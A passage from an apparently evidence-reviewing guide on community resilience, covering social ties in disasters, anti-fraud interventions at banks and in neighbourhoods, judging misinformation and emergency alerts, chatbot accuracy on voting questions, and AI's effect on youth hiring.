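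*Substitute or Complement* (Ye and Aldrich, 2019) studied 561 neighbourhoods hit by Japan's 2011 tsunami, where an average of 2.3% of residents died. It scored each neighbourhood on the number of community halls, public facilities such as libraries and gyms, and non-profit groups per 1,000 residents. Each extra point on this index was associated with a death rate about 0.26 percentage points lower, and the link was strongest in poorer neighbourhoods. Sea wall height made no measurable difference.

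An index like this measures buildings and organisations more directly than friendships. It also gives tiny places very high scores. The highest figure for halls, 45.455 per 1,000 people, is the score a hamlet of 22 people with one hall would get.

Ye and Aldrich also conclude that ties protected people over 65 but not younger people, but this difference may come from a mix-up of units. Their manuscript gives average death rates of 4.629 for older people and 0.013 for younger ones. The first is a percentage, but the second looks like a proportion, equal to 1.3%, since only 1.3% fits the overall average of 2.3%. Yet their regression puts the gap between the age groups at 4.616 points, exactly 4.629 minus 0.013. If the units were mixed, any benefit to younger people would have looked a hundred times too small.

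A better test needs to measure people's ties before the disaster. By luck, researchers had surveyed older residents of Iwanuma, a coastal city, seven months before the tsunami. *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (Aida, Hikichi and colleagues, 2017) followed 860 of them. The death rate on the day of the disaster was 3.2% both for people who had reported meeting friends and for those who had not. After adjustment for age, health and distance from the sea, people who met friends seemed somewhat more likely to have died, as did people who lived with others, but with only 33 deaths these differences could easily be chance. Aida and colleagues suggest that some people may have died helping others or waiting for help.

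Over the next three years, by contrast, 37% of the survivors who had met no friends died, compared with 7.4% of those who had met friends. Most of this fivefold gap came from other differences between the groups, since old and ill people go out less. After adjustment for those differences, the risk of dying was slightly less than half as high for people who had met friends. Illness that the survey missed may explain some of the remaining gap.

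| Study | What it compared | Measure of ties | Deaths where ties were stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich and Sawada | 133 municipalities | Low crime rate | Fewer |
| Ye and Aldrich | 561 neighbourhoods | Halls, public facilities and non-profit groups per head | Fewer, mainly in poorer areas |
| Aida and colleagues | 860 people aged 65 and over | Meeting friends | No clear difference on the day, fewer in the next three years |

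### The argument over Chicago

A heat wave is closer to what a household would face in a summer blackout. In July 1995, one killed 739 people in Chicago, many of them older people living alone without air conditioning (Inside Climate News, *30 Years After Chicago's Deadliest Heat Wave*, 2025). The sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two adjacent neighbourhoods that looked alike in the statistics, North Lawndale and Little Village. The death rate was about ten times as high in North Lawndale. Little Village had crowded pavements, street vendors and plenty of shops, and Klinenberg told PBS that this street life fostered connections that protected people. In North Lawndale, many shops had closed. In his article *Dying Alone* (2001), Klinenberg also blames fear of crime, which kept older people indoors, and public services that expected isolated people to seek them out.

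Critics objected that a difference between two neighbourhoods can't show why particular residents died. Browning, Cagney and colleagues then studied neighbourhoods across the city in 2006. According to Ohio State University, they found that most of the deaths were in poorer areas, and they too linked deaths to commercial decline. But HealthDay's *Killer Heat Waves Do Discriminate* reports that neighbourhoods where residents had close ties were not spared. Klinenberg thought the findings appeared valid. So shops may have saved people by giving them somewhere cool to go, whether or not they knew anyone there.

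*Heat-related deaths during the July 1995 heat wave in Chicago* (1996) avoids some of the problems of comparing places by matching 339 people who died with 339 others of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. People who lived alone had about 2.3 times the odds of dying, and a working air conditioner cut the odds by around 70%. Friends nearby and group activities also seemed to protect people, though those confined to bed have fewer of both.

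A street or block of flats can probably help most by making sure that somebody visits the people who live alone and has somewhere cool or warm to take them. The evidence that a generally friendly street protects anybody is mixed.

### Can a group get its members to prepare?

Researchers can randomly assign people to meetings, which they can't do with friendships. The Los Angeles trial by Eisenman and colleagues randomly assigned 231 Latino residents to either a one-hour small-group discussion led by a community health worker or a mailed leaflet written for Latino households. For each item, the table covers people who lacked it at the start.

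| Had it three months later | Discussion group | Mailed leaflet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency water | 93.3% | 66.7% | 26.6 points |
| Emergency food | 91.7% | 60.6% | 31.1 points |
| Family communication plan | 70.4% | 42.3% | 28.1 points |

Those are big effects for an hour's discussion, but they are self-reported, and people who have sat with a health worker may be more inclined to say they have stocked up. Bradley, McFarland and Clarke (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, point out two further problems. The analysis left out the 44 people who didn't finish, and the discussion group was already slightly ahead on ten of 13 measures before it met. On the overall score, the discussion group rose from 38% to 76% and the leaflet group from 29% to 52%. The discussion group improved by 15 points more, which is still a good result.

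The trial had no group that received neither a meeting nor a leaflet, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come from answering questions about preparedness. It also stopped at three months and measured preparations rather than later harm.

The review by Bradley and colleagues found 27 studies of disaster communication, only two of them randomised. In one of the others, villagers in a flood-prone part of Golestan province in Iran formed disaster teams that mapped the risks, set up a warning system and ran evacuation drills over three months. Afterwards, the odds that a household had taken steps such as making a plan for vulnerable members were 6 to 50 times higher than before. In a comparison area, the odds of some steps rose, at most to 2.7 times their earlier level, and the odds of others fell, in one case by more than half. The researchers didn't choose the areas at random,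 and the results again cover only preparations, not how anyone fared in a flood.

### Bank tellers and the police

Counter staff can interrupt a scam in a way that a leaflet can't. AARP's BankSafe, a free online course of about an hour, teaches bank staff to spot exploitation and step in. In a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches, Virginia Tech researchers compared those who had taken the course with those who hadn't.

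According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019), trained staff stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, while untrained staff stopped $54,384. AARP's claim that trained staff save 12 times more is based on the amounts per employee, $865 against $70. Trained staff also reported more than four times as many suspected cases.

The twelvefold difference is imprecise because it may depend heavily on one customer. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* mentions a customer who avoided losing $500,000. If that case was counted, it makes up more than half of the total saved by trained employees. The published averages imply about 1,040 trained employees, so without that customer they would have saved around $385 each on average, or five to six times as much as untrained colleagues. That would still be impressive.

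Neither AARP's announcement nor Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, a short summary, explains how employees ended up in one group or the other. If more motivated branches took the course, part of the difference existed before the training. Trained staff may also have been quicker to record an odd withdrawal as exploitation. In addition, AARP designed the course and co-wrote the evaluation. AARP has since estimated that firms with trained staff have saved $400 million, but that total alone doesn't show how much customers would have lost without the course.

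The course probably helps. AARP describes a case from Columbus, Ohio, that shows how. A woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash, saying it was for a boat. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into an office and asked about the boat. After 20 minutes, the woman explained that a "sheriff" had threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty. She was supposed to put the money into a cryptocurrency machine. The caller had been holding for 40 minutes on the phone she had left in her car. She wasn't completely sure it was a scam until officers at the police station told her there was no warrant.

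Under Britain's Banking Protocol, staff at banks, building societies, credit unions and post offices learn the warning signs and make an emergency call to bring police to the branch if they suspect a customer is being defrauded. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of fraud in 2025, from 12,034 calls that led to 136 arrests. In one case, a couple had paid a roofing firm £16,000 and come back for another £15,000, and officers arrested the two roofers waiting outside in a van.

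That works out at about £4,900 a call. In the scheme's early years it was £6,077, according to Action Fraud's *100 million of fraud stopped through bank branch rapid response scheme*. The annual total has changed little since 2023, when it was £54.7 million (Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*). By comparison, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025.

These are counts, with no comparison group. They presumably include the whole sum each customer was about to hand over as money saved, but some customers would have backed out anyway, and others may have paid the next day from an app. The scheme also can't reach anyone who never visits a counter. Still, it would be odd to demand a trial before letting clerks call the police when they suspect fraud.

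### Shops, libraries and carers

AARP has also extended its training to shops that sell gift cards, and Walgreens and Best Buy agreed to train their staff. No one seems to have evaluated the shop version. A cashier has a harder job than Pitts had, because other customers are waiting, there is no private office, and the cashier can't see what the person normally buys. A cashier can realistically ask one question, "Has anyone on the phone asked you to get these?" The scammer may have told the victim to lie, so a shop also needs a rule that lets the cashier pause a large sale and fetch a manager.

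Librarians and home carers also see scams in progress, when someone wants help scanning a passport for an online friend or asks for a lift to the bank. They can offer a phone, a quiet place and help finding a genuine number. They shouldn't log in to anyone's bank account or hold a PIN, to keep the person safe and to protect themselves from later accusations. There seem to be no trials of training for either group.

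### Counting talks instead of losses

Community programmes against fraud usually measure how many people they reach. Age UK's *Scams Prevention and Support Programme Report* (2024) is a fair example, though it reports disappointing results more openly than most. With funding from Lloyds Banking Group, the charity gave one-to-one advice to 4,979 older people in England and Wales and talks to 25,850 between January 2022 and December 2023. After the talks, 97% of respondents said they knew more about avoiding scams.

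But people tend to say that about a talk they enjoyed, and feeling informed is a poor guide to whether someone can spot a fake. Six to eight weeks after the one-to-one sessions, Age UK again asked some of the people who had them to rate their own knowledge. Their average rating had fallen from 4.22 to 4.00 out of 5. Only 406 people, about 8%, answered both times. Both ratings came after the session, so they can show how well the effect lasted but not how big it was at first.

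The programme also sent out 488 call-blocking devices, fewer than half of the 1,000 it had planned. People installed 221 of them, and 141 were working at the end. The charity reports that those 141 blocked 99% of suspected scam calls, but about seven in ten of the devices sent out were protecting nobody. Having volunteers plug in the device before they leave would probably do more good than supplying a better one.

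The programme may still have helped. In interviews, many people said they now hung up on callers, and one woman who had felt obliged to answer every call while her husband was ill had learned to let the answering machine take them. But the evaluation can't show whether participants lost less money than similar people who never came. Age UK could have found out more at modest cost by putting half of the applicants, chosen at random, on a six-month waiting list and asking both groups about payments and losses. Such a trial needs a lot of people, but the programme had thousands.

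### A plan for a street, building or club

Nobody has tested the plan below as a whole. It suits ten to twenty homes, such as those on one staircase or one side of a short street, and takes two organisers a couple of evenings.

1. **Ask everyone.** Knock on every door in pairs, ideally with a neighbour the person already knows. Leave a card explaining the idea, and take no for an answer.
2. **Make a contact list on paper.** It needs a name, a door number, a phone number and one outside contact for each home. Everyone who joins gets a copy.
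3. **Make a separate list of urgent needs.** Record what a helper would have to do, such as "breathing machine, battery lasts one night", "daily insulin" or "can't use the stairs". Leave out diagnoses. Two people keep it in sealed envelopes.
4. **Pair people up, and name a backup for each pair.** If the power or phones fail, partners check on each other at agreed times, say ten in the morning and six in the evening. They ask about heat or cold, medicine, equipment and water, and look out for a generator or barbecue indoors.
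5. **Decide what happens if nobody answers.** The partner tries the door, then the outside contact, then the emergency services if there is reason to worry.
6. **Choose a meeting place that works without electricity.** Check that the door opens with an ordinary key, that a wheelchair can get in without a lift, and that more than one person has the key. A library or faith hall may do. Fix a time too, since nobody will be able to ring round.
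7. **Name two people to ring about a suspicious request.** They can say "stop, and let's look up the number". They must never say "that looks fine", because they could be wrong. They don't handle money or see passwords.
8. **Try it twice a year.** Do one round of check-ins without phones and correct the lists.

A backup partner is worth the trouble. If a partner is away one day in five, a pair without a backup fails on those days. If the backup is away just as often, but independently of the partner, both will be away only one day in 25. The real gain will be smaller because people tend to take holidays at the same time.

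A rescuer can also get hurt, although Iwanuma's figures don't prove that helping killed anyone. A 75-year-old shouldn't climb nine dark flights of stairs to check on a neighbour. The plan should pair people in a way that suits the building and let them call for help instead of going themselves.

### Privacy and the people nobody knows

The best objection to the plan is that a list of frail people who live alone would be very useful to a burglar or a fraudster, which is why there should be two lists. The contact list reveals little more than an old phone book did. The needs list can do real damage, so it should be kept on paper, out of the group chat, and include only what a helper has to know. People should be able to see their own entry, change it or have it destroyed. A club or residents' association may also have duties under data-protection law. Anyone who dislikes the idea can still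 have a check-in partner and tell that one person what they need.

Isolated people most need neighbours' help but are harder to reach. The neighbours who come to a first meeting usually know each other already. In Iwanuma, people with severe depressive symptoms had nearly four times the odds of dying on the day of the tsunami, and people with such symptoms are unlikely to volunteer for a rota. Organisers can ask a pharmacist, a housing officer or a meal-delivery driver to pass on an invitation card, since these people can't hand over names.

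Scam advice makes these visits harder. Some of the people Age UK interviewed had learned not to open the door to anyone they weren't expecting. This is sensible, but it also keeps out strangers who want to help. The partner therefore has to meet people beforehand and agree on a time to visit. Partners should never ask about money during the visits.

Police in Britain can also alert the banks of people already known to be at risk of fraud. UK Finance counted 741 of these alerts in 2025, and 32 of 45 forces use the process. With so few alerts, most isolated people will not have this help.

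### When the fraud comes from inside the group

Regulators call it affinity fraud when someone sells a false investment through a church, a club or an ethnic community, often after winning over a respected member. Suppose ten singers in a choir each invest £5,000 and get £250 back after a month. The organiser has simply returned £2,500 of the singers' £50,000. All ten can now honestly tell the rest of the choir that the scheme pays, but their ten reports are no better evidence than one that the investment is real, because the same person paid them all.

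A neighbourhood group gives fraudsters a ready-made audience, so it should ban investment offers and appeals for personal loans from its meetings and chat, however well liked the person making them. The two people who advise on suspicious requests shouldn't sell financial products, and members should check a firm even if a friend has already invested in it. If the group collects money for torches or a battery, two unrelated people should sign for it.

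Relatives can also be the ones committing the fraud. In the BankSafe pilot, a family member was behind 70% of the cases in which staff saved money. That share can't be applied to fraud in general, because staff find what they have learned to look for and, as AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* explains, most of the course deals with perpetrators the victim knows. But it raises a problem with the BankSafe director's advice that people in their fifties and sixties watch their parents' accounts for unusual spending.

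A check-in partner may be the first outsider to notice that a relative is exploiting someone financially. For instance, a nephew might answer every question for his aunt, or her heating might be off even though her pension should cover it. The partner should find a moment to talk to her alone and ask whether she would like help. If she does, or if she can't safely decide for herself, the partner can call the bank's fraud team and the local safeguarding service, which is usually the council in Britain and Adult Protective Services in the US. If the partner confronts the nephew first, he could take away her phone and stop other people from seeing her.

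## Finding reliable information in an emergency or an election

In a storm, or in the last days before an election, people have to decide quickly which reports to act on when real and fake ones appear on the same screen. A warning passed on by a neighbour is only as reliable as its source. Most advice focuses on false claims, but people also come to harm when they ignore a true warning or see so many fakes that they stop trusting anybody. Advice to doubt everything makes both of these more likely.

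### What fakes have changed so far

Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as one of the strongest Atlantic storms on record. The news agency AFP found dozens of AI-made videos of it, most with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora, according to The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*. Some showed sharks in floodwater, and others showed locals partying, swimming and jet skiing as if the storm posed little danger. The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* reports that TikTok removed at least two dozen fakes.

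AI-generated videos of Hurricane Melissa didn't always keep their labels when people reposted them. *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online* (Elmas, 2025) traces one clip that people shared on Facebook as real back to TikTok, where it had an AI label. Other clips showed earlier storms. Jamaica's education minister said she was seeing fakes in many of her WhatsApp groups and asked people to listen to official channels, according to KSL's *Phony AI-generated videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media sites*.

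The jet-ski videos were probably more dangerous than the shark videos, because someone who believes them has a reason to stay at home. But nobody seems to have shown that any of these videos changed what anyone in Jamaica did. Reporters counted videos, which is much easier than finding out who did not evacuate and why.

In December 2025, after a small earthquake, a fake picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, in northern England, spread on social media. It was probably made with AI. Network Rail stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services, BBC News reported in *Trains cancelled over fake bridge collapse image* (2025). The line reopened after about an hour and a half. Stopping the trains was the right decision given what staff knew at the time.

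There is even less evidence that election fakes have had an effect. In January 2024, New Hampshire residents received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out, but there is no estimate of how many people stayed home because of them.

Ordinary rumours have sometimes done more damage than AI-generated fakes. In October 2024, after Hurricane Helene, the US disaster agency FEMA stopped sending staff door to door in parts of North Carolina because of threats against them, while false stories about the agency were spreading widely. Survivors had to go to a fixed help centre instead.

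Loss of trust is harder to observe, but research on tornado warnings gives some idea of the harm it can do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the US with different rates of false warnings. Where that rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people. The areas may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with people ceasing to react to warnings after repeated false alarms.

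### What chatbots told voters

The best-documented problem in the 2026 US midterms was AI products unintentionally giving voters wrong information. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven AI products, including Google's AI search summaries, common voter questions. Its *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

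Accuracy varied widely between products. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The other four averaged about 7%, assuming each product answered the same number of questions.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports the companies' responses. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, where the consumer app's protections don't necessarily apply. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in mid-October that Claude would use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy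 Works, so some of October's errors may predate that change.

An earlier test had similar results. In June, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested each of six models on 150 ordinary voter questions about ten states, in both English and Spanish.

| Model | Accurate and complete answers in English | Fall when asked in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 points |
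| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | More than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 points |

Many of the failures were omissions, such as a missing deadline, but 12% of all English answers were outdated or wrong. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. The researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the failure rates are probably higher than the national average. They asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, so the results are open to the same objection that Anthropic raised.

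The models handled rumours much better. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions based on false claims about fraud or voting machines, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. A chatbot therefore seems more useful for checking a story about rigged machines than for finding out when a county's ballots are due.

Chatbots still make mistakes about elections despite deals for better data. OpenAI had such a deal with Democracy Works (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI, 2026). The Washington Post then asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and that many errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-made. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that users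 were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. These contests get little news coverage, so users have few ways to notice a mistake.

Nobody has counted how many people have missed a vote because of a chatbot, but voters can avoid the risk in a few minutes by checking deadlines, polling places and identification rules on their state or local election office's website. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to the official site less than half the time, so it is better to type the address by hand.

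### Looking up the source

Lateral reading means judging a source by leaving it and looking up what others say about it. The reader opens a new tab, searches for the organisation or person behind the claim, and looks through several results before opening one. Professional fact-checkers work this way. Careful amateurs tend to stay on the page and study its design, "about us" section and spelling, but a fraudster controls all of these and can now use AI to polish them.

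*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake news* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) evaluated an online course for older Americans that taught the method among other skills. The 143 participants judged 64% of headlines correctly before the course and 85% afterwards, while a comparison group barely changed. But participants had chosen to take the course, so they may have been more motivated than the comparison group, and the second test came soon after the course ended. *Improving university students' web savvy* (McGrew and colleagues, 2019), a small classroom experiment, found that the benefit was still present some weeks later.

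Searching online can also mislead. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) reports that searching online to evaluate recent false news articles made people about a fifth more likely to believe them. This is probably because searching with a false story's own wording tends to bring up other sites that repeat it. It helps to search for the source instead of the headline, and to go directly to a broadcaster or agency already known to be reliable. Relying on an AI summary at the top of the results isn't lateral reading, because the summary may draw on the same sites the reader is trying to check.

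### Learning the tricks and pausing to think

Prebunking teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique before they encounter it. A short video might use a harmless example to explain scapegoating, or to show how fearful language makes a weak claim feel urgent. The hope is that people will then spot the technique in a story nobody has checked yet. A simpler method, the accuracy prompt, asks people to consider whether something is true, usually just before they might share it. It rests on the theory that many people share falsehoods through inattention.

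The largest trials of these methods outside a laboratory found small effects. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) tested 90-second videos as YouTube adverts and measured their effect with a single question put to viewers within a day. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin et al., 2024) tested accuracy prompts on Facebook in a trial with 33 million users.

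| Method | Trial | Result | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral reading, with other skills | Moore and Hancock | Correct judgements rose from 64% to 85% | Soon after the course |
| Prebunking video | Roozenbeek and colleagues | Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often | Within a day |
| Accuracy prompt | Lin and colleagues | 2.6% fewer past sharers of misinformation shared it again | Within an hour |

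The figures can't be compared directly, because the approaches range from adverts lasting seconds to courses lasting hours, and the trials measured different things. Only the Facebook trial recorded what people did in ordinary life. Its effect on any one person is tiny, but it could matter to a company that can show the prompt to everyone at almost no cost. *Combating misinformation* (Fazio et al., 2024) tested nine approaches side by side on 33,233 Americans and found that a wide variety of them helped people tell true headlines from false ones.

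*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used false claims written entirely by AI. The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to read one of four briefings or none. The fullest briefing described 13 groups of persuasion tactics, gave people practice on three claims, and reminded them that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7.

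The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance. The gain was 0.42 points on topics that participants called unfamiliar and close to zero on familiar ones. An accuracy prompt alone produced no detectable improvement. People given the longer briefings were more likely to drop out, and nobody retested the participants. The full briefing improved a language model's judgement by 1.29 points, several times the gain for people.

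How long the effect of prebunking lasts depends on the format. In five experiments with 11,759 people, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) found that texts and videos could still work after a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. Faunalytics' summary of this research, *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, describes the protection as modest and quick to fade without reinforcement, so families would have to repeat the prebunking, as with scam training.

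Asking an AI to judge each story may not teach people to judge stories themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people discussed news items with an AI system. They judged items about 21% better with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by about 15%.

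### Do these lessons make people doubt the truth?

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts containing a fact-check, tips on judging news, or coverage of the misinformation problem. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false statements on a four-point scale. In the US, a fact-check that named the politician responsible lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 points but also lowered belief in the true ones by 0.11.

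That can do more harm than good, because most news that people see is true. On those figures, anyone who reads more than about three true stories for every false one loses more belief in truths than in falsehoods. This calculation gives every story equal weight, although doubting one flood warning could matter more than doubting a hundred stories about politicians.

People who cite the study tend to leave out some of its limits. Hoes and colleagues followed up only the American sample, where every effect, including the good ones, had gone within a week. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant. The familiar tips on spotting fake news didn't significantly lower belief in true statements in the US or Poland, and the American fact-checks still left people better at telling true from false overall. A month after publication, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Author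 Correction*, declared funding from Meta and one author's commercial affiliation as competing interests.

The study also didn't test lateral reading, prebunking or accuracy prompts, so it can't show whether they have this side effect. An earlier reanalysis of eight studies concluded that prebunking games made people more suspicious without improving their judgement. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos did improve judgement. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier result. However, two of the researchers behind the larger analysis helped to develop prebunking, and other pooled analyses have been less favourable, so the question probably isn't settled. In the trial by Guo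 and colleagues, belief in true claims was almost identical whichever briefing people had read.

A household can reduce the risk of dismissing true stories by practising on them as well as on false ones, just as a family's scam practice should include a genuine call. Someone who sees only fakes in training will reasonably start to expect them everywhere.

### Waiting to be sure

People rarely obey the first warning they get. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed decades of research on disasters and found that people usually look for confirmation first. They turn on the television, ring a relative or look outside to see what the neighbours are doing, which researchers call "milling".

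Confirming a warning helps people understand the danger and agree on what to do, but it takes time. In May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. The US National Weather Service interviewed survivors and found that most residents hadn't taken shelter at the first warning. They had waited for a second siren, a broadcast or the sight of the storm, partly because the town's sirens had sounded so often before. Kuligowski and Mileti (2009) found that survivors of the World Trade Center attack who sought more information also took longer to start leaving.

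The popular advice to verify everything can be dangerous in an emergency. People already delay acting while they check information, and this advice encourages them to check more. Because fakes are easy to make, waiting also seems reasonable.

### How alerts arrive and how they go wrong

In the US, the UK and much of Europe, the loudest phone alerts use cell broadcast, in which a mast sends one message to every compatible phone in range, with a distinctive sound. The authorities don't need anyone's number, nobody has to install an app, and network congestion doesn't delay the message. Phones that are switched off, in flight mode or out of range will miss it. Many American towns also send local alerts by text or email to people who sign up. In November 2025 a ransomware attack knocked out CodeRED, a service many of these towns used to send them, so households shouldn't rely on sign-up alerts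 alone.

An official alert can be wrong. At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". A state employee had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. At 8:20, the state's emergency agency posted on Twitter that there was no missile, but the correction didn't reach phones until 38 minutes after the alert. Someone who took shelter and then checked a second official channel could have stopped worrying 25 minutes sooner. CDC researchers who studied Twitter messages from that morning found that distrust of the authorities became a theme once people knew about the mistake.

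An alert can also come too late. Early on the morning of 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning for parts of Valencia. The regional government didn't send its phone alert until 20:11, when floodwater had already trapped many of the more than 220 people who died in the province. The agency's warning was public all day, so people who waited for their phones to sound lost the hours in which they could have left safely.

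Faking a broadcast alert is possible but takes some effort. Lee and colleagues (*This is Your President Speaking*, 2019) built a fake mobile phone mast from commercially available equipment and calculated that four such masts could reach about 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium. Criminals can more easily send an ordinary text or WhatsApp message made to look official. A real alert never asks for a payment, password or card number, so any message that does is a fraud, however urgent it sounds.

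A battery radio gives people a second source of information that doesn't depend on phone masts or home internet. It also provides details that short alerts leave out, such as which roads are closed or where to collect water. In the US, a weather radio can sound an alarm at night and wake people whose phones are off. In November 2025 the US communications regulator warned that intruders had hijacked radio stations' equipment to play false emergency tones. But an attacker has to break into two unconnected channels to fool a household on both.

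### When to act and when to check

People can mostly resolve the conflict between acting fast and verifying by comparing the harm each mistake would do. Suppose flood warnings in one valley are right only one time in ten, and each false alarm wastes half an hour upstairs with the children. A family that obeys every warning loses four and a half hours for each real flood, which is worth it to be upstairs when the flood comes. With a request for money, it is safer to verify first, because an hour's delay rarely hurts a genuine charity, while a payment to a fraudster may be gone in minutes.

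| Message | Do at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, flood or missile warning | Take shelter or move to higher ground | Before sharing it or going back |
| Notice not to drink the tap water | Use bottled or stored water | Before buying a filter from a link |
| "It's safe, the storm has turned away" | Stay protected | Before relaxing any precaution |
| "Your polling place has moved" | Keep to the existing plan | On the election office's site |
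| Appeal for victims | Nothing | On the charity's own site, before paying |

In an emergency, reassuring messages deserve more suspicion than frightening ones, because someone who believes a false all-clear gives up protection she already had. Going indoors on an unconfirmed warning is easy and safe, but people should confirm any warning that tells them to do something risky, such as driving through floodwater or swallowing a home remedy.

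People can check information much faster if they have chosen their sources beforehand, and two or three are enough. For most households these would be the national weather or civil protection service, a local public broadcaster, and the council or county emergency office, with the election office added before a vote. Families can write the web addresses and the broadcaster's radio frequency on the same sheet of paper as their phone numbers. They can also agree that one of these sources is enough to confirm a warning, and that they will take shelter before looking for confirmation.

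People can wait to share until they have made that check, unless a neighbour may be in immediate danger. In that case, somebody should knock or ring at once and say exactly where the warning came from. In a group chat, a link to the official notice is better than a forwarded video because others can open it and see whether the notice has changed.

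## Preparing household finances for job loss

People usually get more warning of a job loss than of a flood or a fraudulent call, but the harm lasts much longer. A displaced worker, someone who loses an established job because the work has gone, may earn less for many years. Economists still disagree about how much AI is affecting the current job market, but the preparations are mostly the same whether the cause of a job loss is AI, a recession or a takeover.

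### AI and jobs in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The cut is far smaller than the survey's margin of error, so employment was essentially flat. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but this was because about 178,000 people left the workforce (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Prices had also risen faster than wages over the year. In a market like this, most people who have a job keep it, but people without one may struggle to find work.

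The strongest evidence that AI is contributing to lower employment concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in other occupations. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers is mainly due to reduced hiring rather than more dismissals.

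Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, while firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year. Fewer young people are leaving these jobs too, so fewer vacancies open up.

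Statistics Canada researchers found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring had fallen more in the jobs that AI affects least.

| Country and measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| US: employment, ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
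| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| Canada: monthly hiring rate, ages 15–29, 2022 to August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

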